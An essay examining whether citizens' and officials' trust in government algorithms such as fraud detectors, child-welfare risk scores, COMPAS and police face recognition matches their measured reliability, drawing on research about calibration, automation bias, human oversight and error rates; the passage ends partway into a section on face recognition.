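# Does public trust in government AI match how reliable the systems are?

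## What it means for trust to match reliability

Governments use algorithms to select benefit claims for investigation, estimate whether a defendant will return to court, match faces against stored photographs and answer questions from the public. The term government AI covers any such system, from a simple risk score to a chatbot built on a language model, that a public body uses to make or inform decisions or to answer the public. All of these systems are sometimes wrong, so the people who depend on them, inside and outside government, have to decide how far to trust them.

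When a caller to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, alleges neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, the worker's screen also showed a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. A higher score meant a greater estimated chance that the county would later remove a child from the home or that somebody would report the child again. If the removal part of the score reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some scores were wrong for a while because live database queries returned zeros in place of real values. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some removal scores were more than 12 points too low. The tool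 displayed only the score and did not mark the ones affected by the fault.

That worker should probably have trusted the score as much as it deserved, and the same seems to hold for a benefit claimant or a judge. We need evidence to tell whether citizens' and officials' trust actually tracks how often these systems are wrong. But "as much as it deserved" can refer to several different quantities, and a person's trust can match one of them without matching another.

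### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with questions. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the system and its operator that would justify depending on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, though ideally they go together. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, which researchers measure by observing the person's behavior.

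Reliability, meaning how often a system's outputs are right in the task an agency uses it for, is only one part of trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems that change over time, lists other parts that European policy documents recognise, including transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. Low trust in a reliable system is therefore a mismatch, but it may be reasonable. For example, a citizen may correctly believe that a system is accurate and still distrust it because nobody will explain its decisions.

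Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Karen Jones's view that we can trust only things with wills, and that we merely rely on machinery. She uses "will" broadly enough to include government bodies. Survey researchers still ask about trust in algorithms, and the answers are hard to dismiss as meaningless. Jones's distinction is useful for interpreting them, because a claimant who says she distrusts the fraud algorithm may be giving her opinion of the agency that runs it.

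People can rely on a system they do not trust. A claimant may think a benefits system is hopeless but use it anyway because the agency offers no other way to claim. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) notes that people use technology because it is convenient, because an organisation requires it, or because they have no alternative. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI answers less than answers from human experts but relied on the AI answers more, apparently because the AI was easy to reach and let them ask anonymously.

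It is just as common for people to trust a tool and not follow it. An Allegheny worker may believe that the score measures risk well but decide against its recommendation because the caller's account was reassuring or because the county looked into the same family a month ago. This is called an override, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the worker distrusts the score. For this reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues object to studies that treat adherence as the same thing as trust.

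Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work still draws on, explain why trust and reliance can differ. Information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs shape trust, and trust contributes to an intention to rely, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may lack the time to switch it on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or explore what the system can do. Surveys of trust and logs of behaviour therefore can't replace each other, because their results may differ for the same people.

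### Right 90% of the time

A system that sorts people can flag someone it should have left alone (a false positive) or miss someone it should have flagged (a false negative). How many of each error it makes depends on the base rate, the share of people in the whole group who belong in the flagged category.

Suppose an agency runs a fraud detector over 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% are committing fraud. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

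| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 88,200 | 88,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system correctly flags 1,800 fraudulent claimants and correctly clears 88,200 honest ones. It is therefore right about 90,000 of the 100,000 people, and the agency could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. Yet only 1,800 of the 11,600 people it flags, about 16%, are fraudulent. This share is called the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person really belongs in the category. It is low here because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a tenth of the honest claimants is far more people than nine tenths of the fraudulent ones. If fraud were ten times as common and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 18,000 fraudulent claimants and 8,000 honest ones, so about 69%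 of its flags would be right. A system that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 98%, but would catch no fraud.

Evaluations of risk scores often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen fraudulent claimant higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Coin-tossing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. If we treat the flag in the example as a score with two values, its AUC is 0.90, because the system flags only the fraudulent claimant in 81% of such pairs and ties in another 18%. The calculation does not use the base rate, so the AUC is useful for comparing tools, but a caseworker cannot tell from it alone how far to believe a flag.

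Which figure trust should match depends on what a person needs to know. A caseworker reviewing a flagged file should go by the 16%. An honest claimant concerned about her own risk of being flagged needs the 10% false positive rate, and an auditor worried about lost money needs to know that the system misses a tenth of fraudulent claimants. Hardly anyone in the process is asking the question that the 90% headline figure answers. The flag is still useful at 16%, because a flagged claimant is nearly eight times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. That is a good enough reason to open the claimant's file, but nowhere near enough to stop their payments.

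### Calibration

Lee and See, who wrote about cockpits, ships and factory controls, define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse, or relying on a system where one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of capability, and it leads to disuse. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers might have brought.

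Someone can have roughly the right overall level of trust and still distinguish poorly between more and less capable systems. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, as when an official trusts a detector whose flags are right 69% of the time only slightly more than one whose flags are right 16% of the time.

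Trust has high functional specificity when people judge each component or output of a system separately. In the fraud example, they would treat a flag quite differently from the absence of a flag, since the system is right about 99.8% of the people it does not flag. Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's reliability changes. Allegheny workers with this kind of trust would have discounted the score while the queries were returning zeros and relied on it again after the repair.

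The laboratory work that Lee and See reviewed offers some evidence that people can do this. Operators who saw one automatic controller fail did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But trust was not proportional to reliability. It tended to reflect a system's worst behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable results reduced it more than a large constant one. Some studies found that trust fell quickly once reliability dropped below a certain level, but their estimates of that level ranged from 60% to 90%, and Lee and See concluded that there is no single threshold. Many of these operators could watch their machines succeed and fail minute by minute, which few users of government AI can do.

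Trust can also match a system's reliability on average without matching it in individual cases. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn of a model's limitations, puts much more weight on users' ability to recognise when reliability is high or low, and to adapt, than on their average level of trust. Suppose two caseworkers each uphold 1,800 of the 11,600 fraud flags. Both agree with the system about 16% of the time, which is how often its flags are right. One upholds exactly the correct flags, while the other chooses at random and upholds some 280 correct flags and 1,520 false ones. A study that recorded only their rate of agreement would score them the same.

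The careful caseworker shows appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers that use competing measures of these behaviours. A person who accepts everything an accurate system suggests can get good results without judging whether the advice is right, as the review points out, but those results last only while the system stays accurate.

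Judging whether trust matches reliability requires knowing which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibration as a goal for well-defined problems but argue that researchers have overextended it to decisions with no known correct answer, no stable standard and no fixed set of options. Their objection applies to some government uses more than others. An investigation can often establish whether a claimant lied about her income. A child-welfare hotline's risk score is harder to check, because removal from the home depends partly on what the county does after the call, and the absence of a removal does not prove that the county was right to leave the family alone. Chatbot answers are also hard to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, an answer in ordinary language can be partly correct. In such cases, the validity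 of any claim about calibrated trust depends on the standard chosen for judging the outputs.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available information that it is wrong, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem that the system failed to report, as when a caseworker approves a suspicious claim because it was not flagged. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or against the evidence of other sources, as when a caseworker cuts off a claimant because of a flag even though payslips in the file show that the claim is honest.

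In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

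These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Their answers to a questionnaire would therefore have suggested that they relied on it too little. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not, so automation bias should be used cautiously as an argument for removing the machine. These students had little at stake, but the bias is not confined to laboratories of that era. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

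Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people give an algorithm less weight than its record deserves, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of their experiments, 361 participants played admissions officers forecasting how well business students would do. Some first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw a statistical model's forecasts, their own, or both, next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus over ten further cases. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts in practice were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst and his colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

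De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the two seemingly contradictory findings come largely from different kinds of task. Research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the truth. Research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster makes mistakes and the algorithm's are visible. Government AI does both kinds of work. Somebody can check whether a face match is correct, but nobody can yet check a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date. Officials can also follow advice that agrees with what they already believe, including stereotypes, and discount the rest. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, examines this selective adherence, which an average rate of agreement would not reveal.

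### What citizens and officials get to see

Most people affected by government AI never see it at work. An honest claimant in the fraud example learns at most whether the system flagged her, and the 88,200 honest people it didn't flag may never learn that it scored them. None of them can work out from their own experience that the false positive rate is 10%. Official disclosure doesn't necessarily help. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, found that the entries gave affected people little insight into how decisions are made, where officials have discretion, or how to challenge a harm.

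Citizens' trust must then come largely from sources other than the system's track record. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip shape people's trust in things they have had no direct contact with. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that affected communities' general distrust of the child welfare system influenced how they saw the algorithmic tools.

Officials see many individual cases, which gives them better but lopsided evidence. A caseworker who investigates every flag will find that more than five in six are false. She can't tell from this that she is finding fraud at nearly eight times the rate of a random check, and she may never see the cases of the 200 fraudulent claimants whom the system missed. She therefore judges the system almost entirely by its flags, most of which are wrong, and experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this will make her trust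 it less. If she stops using it, she also stops learning about it. Lee and See point out that people mostly have to rely on automation to observe it, so they don't use a system they distrust and have little chance to regain trust in it. A colleague who upholds every flag without investigating never learns that most are false, and can go on trusting the system for years.

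## Four views of whether trust matches reliability

Citizens and officials see so little of how government AI performs that their trust is unlikely to match its reliability closely. Researchers disagree about the direction of the mismatch and how much it matters. Some think that people trust these systems too little and lose the benefits. Others think that officials trust them too much, and that rules requiring a human check hide the problem. There is also evidence that citizens' trust depends mainly on the agency and its purpose, in which case the system's error rate has little effect on it. Some philosophers and lawyers think that error rates alone are not a good standard for trust.

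### Trust is too low

Officials make mistakes too. A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, with or without a risk score. If a statistical tool predicts this better than the judge does, a judge who disregards it will, on average, jail more people who would have returned or release more who will not. Green (2021) is a sharp critic of how governments use such tools, but in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* he cites a finding by Kleinberg and colleagues, best known for their work on bail, that algorithms make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

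The argument about fairness is similar. Two claimants in identical circumstances can get different answers from two caseworkers, or from the same caseworker on different days, while a system applies one rule to both. Green notes that the public often wants to limit the discretion of unelected officials because it fears biased or arbitrary treatment. So anyone who distrusts the algorithm and insists on a human decision is choosing a process with its own errors. Those errors are harder to see because nobody tests a caseworker on 100,000 cases and counts the mistakes.

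Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) extend this reasoning to the public in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister. They argue that low trust makes people miss out on benefits by slowing the introduction of systems that work. In their survey of 3,727 UK adults, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and only 20% as an opportunity, while 38% named a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to adopting AI.

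Gilbert and Zandermann compare AI with two earlier technologies. Genetically modified crops still have small markets in many countries because the public dislikes them, even though they could help reduce food scarcity. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident and the protests that followed, and Gilbert and Zandermann say it then relied more on fossil fuels and paid more for electricity. The individuals harmed in these cases are hard to identify. So would be a claimant whose payment arrives three weeks late because her agency abandoned a faster system.

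Gilbert and Zandermann call for "justified trust", which requires confidence in both the government's intentions and the system's competence, and they say that marketing alone cannot produce it. They want agencies to try systems out in real services and improve the ones that cause harm or bring no benefit. They would judge a system by whether it improves on an imperfect status quo rather than by whether it is free from error. That is a sensible way to choose between a system and the officials who now do the job, but an agency can use it only if it knows how often each is wrong.

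This is also the main gap in the argument. To show that trust is too low, and not just low, we would need to compare it with the reliability of particular systems. The 38% figure doesn't help much, because it concerns AI tools that people choose to use, which Gilbert and Zandermann themselves separate from the benefit and policing systems that people are merely exposed to. They also found that 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. But someone who uses a chatbot every week learns nothing from it about the error rate of a fraud detector, so if using it makes her trust the detector more, that trust is no better informed than before.

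The claim about officials has a similar weakness. Research showing that a good algorithm can outperform unaided officials does not show that the one an agency bought does. Green reports notably high error rates among tools that governments have used in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare. Even a tool that outperforms the official may not improve the official's decisions, because its effect depends on which advice the official rejects.

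### Officials trust too much, and the human check fails

From September 2004 to April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's computer system for deciding who was eligible for public benefits. One rule denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. State auditors sampled its cases and found at least one error in 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases, yet eligibility workers had reviewed and finalised the system's decisions.

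Citron attributes this failure to automation bias, and she expects the problem to get worse over time. Benefit rules are complicated, and workers who think of themselves as data processors lose the motivation to learn them. Eventually, they may be unable to check the system even if they want to. She concludes that human review makes little meaningful difference.

Citron thinks that the same bias affects hearing officers, who are supposed to catch what caseworkers miss. Claimants are also badly placed to correct these officers. Colorado's system, for example, sent notices that did not explain why it had ended someone's benefits, and it kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. A federal program that matches names against child-support records picked the wrong man for a debt of $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's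 office of the mistake. Citron suggests that such delays may come from officials' belief that the computer is infallible, though ordinary bureaucratic slowness would also explain them.

Some of the Colorado evidence does not fit her explanation. Eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published nearly 6,000 pages of instructions for such workarounds. Many workers evidently knew that the system was wrong but had no proper way to correct it. Florida's workers had the same difficulty in 2005. The state's online application form had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, and workers could not overrule the form because it was the only way to apply. These cases are good evidence that human review can fail on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it fails because reviewers trust the machine. Training workers to be more sceptical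 would have done little for those who had no means of overriding the system.

Green asks whether any evidence supports the laws that require human review. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, most of them proposed or enacted legislation. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

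Green finds that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off each one. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most studies find that they misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are usually supposed to be free to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Reviewers often have that freedom already. As for understanding, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more inclined to trust a recommendation even when it was wrong.

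One reason to expect this is that an agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. The argument is persuasive when the reviewer has only the information the algorithm had. But a reviewer may know something the algorithm does not, such as what a caller said on the phone. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the erroneous scores.

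Green also objects that the promise of human oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consult COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court required judges to keep their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

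Human oversight also provides someone to blame when a system fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, their chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although by his own admission the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies that supplied the system also blamed its operators. Austria's public employment service praises the precision of the algorithm that helps it decide what support jobseekers get, but describes the algorithm as a mere second opinion when critics object.

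Green therefore thinks that legislators and the public trust human oversight of algorithms too much. He does not claim that officials simply overtrust the algorithms, since some of the studies he cites found that people rejected accurate advice, and he notes that judges often override recommendations to release defendants. He would make agencies justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that their staff can use it well, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Citron's remedies focus more on individual cases. She would warn hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain how far they relied on the computer. She would also make agencies test their software on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts.

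### Trust follows the institution and the purpose

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, doubt that most citizens have formed an opinion of the system itself, although arguments about too much or too little trust assume they have. They argue that citizens judge an algorithm by what they are familiar with, such as the police or the health service, and by whether they worry about problems such as burglary or cancer. In a survey of 2,661 Germans, support for an algorithm depended much more on trust in the institutions concerned and on the importance of the problem than on how well the algorithm performed.

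The researchers think performance mattered so little because respondents had no frame of reference for it. This is plausible, since if an agency says its software predicts 85% of burglaries, hardly anyone knows whether that is good, how many false alarms the software produces, or how well an experienced officer with a map could do. The researchers add that performance may matter much more when people hear about an actual failure.

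If this account is right, trust could be too high or too low in any given case, but only by accident. Suppose one agency runs two fraud detectors, and 69% of the flags from one are correct but only 16% of the flags from the other. A citizen whose trust depends on the agency will trust both detectors equally, and will keep doing so if the better one gets worse. Wenzelburger and colleagues point out that people may accept a system that falls short of public values because they like the agency, or reject a well-designed one for reasons unrelated to its design. They add that politicians can promote or attack an algorithm without mentioning its technical features, and that agencies may feel little public pressure to justify the choices they build into it.

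Experience of an institution seems to affect trust in the same way. *License to build* (Parker, 2025) summarises several years of surveys and discussions that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held with the public. Bad encounters with the police can affect people's views of biometric technologies such as face recognition, and people who had used poor digital tools in healthcare doubted that the health service would use AI well.

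People can reasonably judge a system by the agency behind it. An agency that tests its software and corrects mistakes promptly will probably run better systems than one that doesn't, and citizens can often find out which kind an agency is. Colorado took about two years to fix the rule affecting cancer patients after a newspaper reported the problem. Anyone who followed that story had good grounds to distrust the state's next system before knowing anything about it. But an agency's reputation is a crude guide. It doesn't help citizens tell a reliable system from an unreliable one in the same agency, and much of it comes from matters unrelated to software, such as how an officer behaved at a traffic stop ten years ago.

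### Error rates are the wrong yardstick

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to how people usually pose the problem: "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust", she writes in *How to trust intelligently* (2013). Sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She concludes that governments and companies should worry less about trust than about trustworthiness.

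O'Neill says that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. She is writing about people and institutions, but her criteria apply easily to an agency that uses an algorithm. If the agency in the fraud example published its detector's 90% accuracy but didn't disclose that only 16% of its flags are correct, it would do badly on honesty. A claimant who found out would have reason to trust the agency less, even though the detector was as reliable as before.

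No published figure could remove the need for trust. In a lecture whose text the University of Cambridge hosts, the speaker argues that we need trust precisely because all guarantees are incomplete. An error rate describes past cases and doesn't guarantee that the next decision will be right, that the agency will keep testing the system or that anyone will correct a mistake. A claimant has to trust that these things will happen, and the agency's conduct is better evidence of whether they will than the detector's record.

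The political scientist Pippa Norris applies similar criteria to governments as a whole, and she has data. She considers an institution trustworthy if it is competent, honest and impartial. WAPOR's summary of her book *In Praise of Skepticism* distinguishes credulous trust, which overestimates an institution's performance, from cynical mistrust, which underestimates it. Sceptical judgment lies between the two, when people predict an institution's performance reasonably accurately from its past performance and the safeguards against dishonesty. This is close to what the automation literature calls calibrated trust, except that people are judging the whole institution.

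*Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) compares survey answers from about 80 societies with experts' ratings of how well each society was governed. In open societies, where the media are free, people trusted their governments more if the experts rated them better. This relationship was absent in closed societies and weaker where education levels were lower. Norris concludes that people can judge their governments fairly well if they have the information and the skills to use it. Her figures are national averages, so they can't show whether citizens distinguish a good agency from a bad one in the same country, let alone a good algorithm from a bad one. Citizens of a democracy may be little better informed about government algorithms than people living under censorship, because newspapers in an open society report corruption and failing hospitals, but few of them can report error rates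 that an agency has never published.

Lawyers have another reason to look beyond error rates. A claimant who knows she is honest knows that the flag on her file is wrong, however accurate the system is on average. She needs a chance to say so to someone who can act on it. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that people should have meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions when a score has put them in the wrong category. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) goes further and opposes inducing vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation predicts that they would be better off. On this view, making a system more accurate would not make up for denying people a hearing.

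Automation may also damage the agency's own authority. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies are given power because of their expertise and ability to respond nimbly, and that an agency which loses these qualities through automation undermines the case for its own existence. They want agencies to adopt tools that strengthen those qualities. Green adds that greater accuracy can sometimes make matters worse. Many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which better software makes more effective. They could reasonably distrust the technology more as it improves.

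Members of the public seem to share some of these concerns. Parker reports that people preferred an explanation they could understand to greater accuracy when they had to choose. They also wanted ways to appeal and worried about the power and profits of the companies that supply the systems.

A broader standard is harder to apply, however. If trust should depend on reliability, honesty, fairness, the right of appeal and the distribution of power, there is some justification for almost any level of trust. An agency with a terrible error rate could point to its appeals process, and an opponent of an excellent system could always find a quality it lacks. Error rates also matter to the other criteria, since people commonly judge fairness by comparing error rates across groups, and the right of appeal is valuable largely because systems make mistakes. Error rates are better described as a necessary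 part of the standard but not the whole of it.

### Which views can be true together

Claims that trust is too low and claims that it is too high mostly concern different people. Gilbert and Zandermann write about the public, and Citron mainly about officials. Citizens could easily trust a system too little while officials rely on it too much.

The fraud example shows the harm each mistake would do. If public distrust makes the agency give up its detector and investigate 11,600 claimants at random, it will find about 232 fraudulent claimants instead of the 1,800 the detector would have found. If the agency keeps the detector but its caseworkers stop payments on every flag without checking, they will cut off 9,800 honest claimants. A country could suffer both harms at once, with protesters blocking a useful system in one agency while caseworkers in another accept a poor one's results without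 checking.

Some citizens may trust government AI too much, and some officials too little. Citron expects some people to believe an online tool that wrongly tells them they probably don't qualify for benefits, and these people may never apply. Judges who override recommendations for release may be relying too little on their tools. Both errors can occur in the same office, or even in the same caseworker on different files.

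Citizens' trust can also depend on officials' behaviour. Gilbert and Zandermann report that people feel more comfortable with AI when there are safeguards such as human oversight. If Green is right that this safeguard usually fails, then agencies can increase public trust by adding a reviewer who doesn't improve the decisions. People would then trust the system more for a plausible but mistaken reason. Because this doesn't require anyone to lie, it seems to me one of the more likely ways for trust and reliability to diverge.

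The German findings describe how people form their trust, while O'Neill addresses what they should base it on, so the two are compatible and may even support each other. If citizens judge an algorithm by the agency behind it, and their opinion of the agency is accurate, they are doing roughly what O'Neill recommends. However, they still could not tell which of the agency's systems are more reliable.

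Green's proposals are also closer to the case for adoption than his criticisms suggest. He would let an algorithm make most of the decision when a task needs little discretion and rigorous tests have shown that the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse in such cases. Kleinberg and colleagues could probably accept that. Their position conflicts much more seriously with *Inalienable Due Process*. Someone who counts errors will want to use a system that makes fewer mistakes than officials even if it gives people no real hearing, which someone who regards the hearing as a right will oppose.

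### What the disagreement turns on

**Are error rates knowable?** Citron's count of 900 incorrect rules comes from notes on the repairs she obtained through a public-records request, so it leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had found. A count of faulty rules is also not an error rate. For predictions such as the Allegheny score, even a diligent agency may be unable to find out how often the system was right. If error rates are mostly unknown, people have little choice but to judge the agency.

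Gilbert and Zandermann expect credible evidence of good performance to build trust, which depends on whether citizens respond to error rates. If people ignore such evidence, a better system will not win their support, and an agency would gain more by improving its reputation. Publishing more figures would help if people never hear them, but not if they hear them and take no notice. People who don't respond to a bare percentage might still respond to a comparison, such as one with the error rate of the officials whom the system assists.

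**Can officials spot errors?** The same override rate can do good or harm, depending on which advice officials reject. Suppose a tool answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an official rejects a fifth of its advice. If she rejects advice at random, she will be right 68% of the time, since she keeps 64 correct answers in every 100 and reverses 4 wrong ones. If she rejects only wrong advice, she will always be right. Officials who can't spot errors would do better to follow a good tool every time, but they also provide no protection against a bad one. Evidence that officials can't spot errors could therefore support either more automation or stricter limits on adopting algorithms, depending on how good the tools are.

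**Do campaigns help people tell good systems from bad ones, or only change how much they trust both?** Governments can train officials, explain how systems work or invite the public to see them, as Gilbert and Zandermann propose. A campaign that raises trust in good and bad systems equally will reduce unwarranted distrust of the good ones but increase misplaced trust in the bad ones. To detect this, researchers have to measure trust in at least two systems of different quality, before and after the campaign. Checking matters because, as Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues, misplaced trust has no value to the people who place it but can be very valuable to those who want to deceive them.

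**What counts as appropriate?** Evidence alone can't settle how much trust is appropriate. Someone has to decide whether missing a fraudulent claimant is as bad as flagging an honest one, whether to compare the system with perfection or with the officials it assists, and how many additional mistakes to accept in exchange for a right of appeal. Two people could accept every number in the fraud example and still disagree about whether an honest claimant should trust the detector, because one might be thinking of how much more fraud the agency catches and the other of what happens when the claimant calls to report a mistake.

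## How often government systems are wrong and what is published about it

Public trust in a system can match its reliability only if someone has measured that reliability and told people the result. For much of government AI, nobody outside the agency knows the error rate, and sometimes the agency doesn't either. Better figures exist for police face recognition, reoffending risk scores and chatbots that answer questions about benefits, but the published figures often cover only one kind of error or come from tests easier than the real task.

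### Scores that predict reoffending

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) cites an AUC of 0.68 for COMPAS, the score at issue in the Loomis case. This means that COMPAS ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender about 68% of the time. The German credit agency Schufa reports an AUC of 0.81 for its banking score.

By a rough estimate, about 48% of the people COMPAS labels high risk will reoffend within four years. The estimate assumes, as Rebitschek and colleagues do for simplicity, that the score has a single cutoff and that its two error rates are equal. With one cutoff, the AUC is one minus the average of the two error rates, so an AUC of 0.68 means that both are 32%. The researchers give a base rate of 30.6% for a new offence within four years, so out of 1,000 people, 306 will reoffend and 694 will not. COMPAS would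 correctly flag 208 of the first group and wrongly flag 222 of the second.

Courts see several risk levels rather than a single flag, so the real figures differ. But a "high risk" label from a tool of this quality may mean little more than a 50% chance. The label is still more informative than the base rate, which would put everyone at 31%.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

These calculations wrongly treat the court's records as complete. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed his hearing only if the judge releases him. The decision that the tool is supposed to inform therefore also determines which defendants' outcomes the court can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

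Suppose a tool labels 300 defendants high risk. Judges detain 200 of them and release the other 100, of whom 30 miss their court date. An analyst working from the court's records would report that 30% of the high-risk labels were right. But nobody knows how many of the 200 detained defendants would have missed theirs. The true share could be anywhere from 10% (30 of 300), if all of them would have turned up, to 77% (230 of 300), if none would have.

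An analyst who assumes that the detained defendants resemble the released ones is probably wrong, because judges know things the tool doesn't. A judge may release a high-risk defendant because his employer came to court to vouch for him. If judges use such information well, the defendants they release are safer than the ones they detain, and 30% is too low. If irrelevant details mislead judges, 30% may be about right or even too high. Collecting more years of records doesn't help, since each year has the same gap.

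The gap also affects tools that developers build from these records. If judges released high-risk defendants only when an employer vouched for them, and the records don't mention employers, a new tool will predict that high-risk defendants will usually return to court. It will underestimate the risk of those nobody vouches for.

Benefit agencies have a similar problem when they investigate only the claimants their system flags. The agency in the fraud example can't find out that it missed 200 fraudulent claimants unless it also investigates some of the 88,400 people it didn't flag. It could investigate a random sample of them, but fraud in that group is so rare that 1,000 investigations would find only about two cases. A reasonably precise estimate would require something like 10,000 investigations, which would find about 23.

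Courts can't realistically release defendants at random to measure how they behave. But when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges then shows how some of the defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used this method to study bail decisions. It can't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

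Rebitschek and colleagues also mention that official statistics on reoffending leave out people who commit another crime and aren't caught. Some of the score's apparent false positives may therefore be correct predictions, and some people it seems to have rightly classed as low risk may have offended again. If police catch offenders more often in one neighbourhood than in another, a tool trained on arrests will partly predict where the police go.

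### Searching for a face

Face recognition is easier to test because testers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2013. They now run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The government commissioned an independent test in late 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

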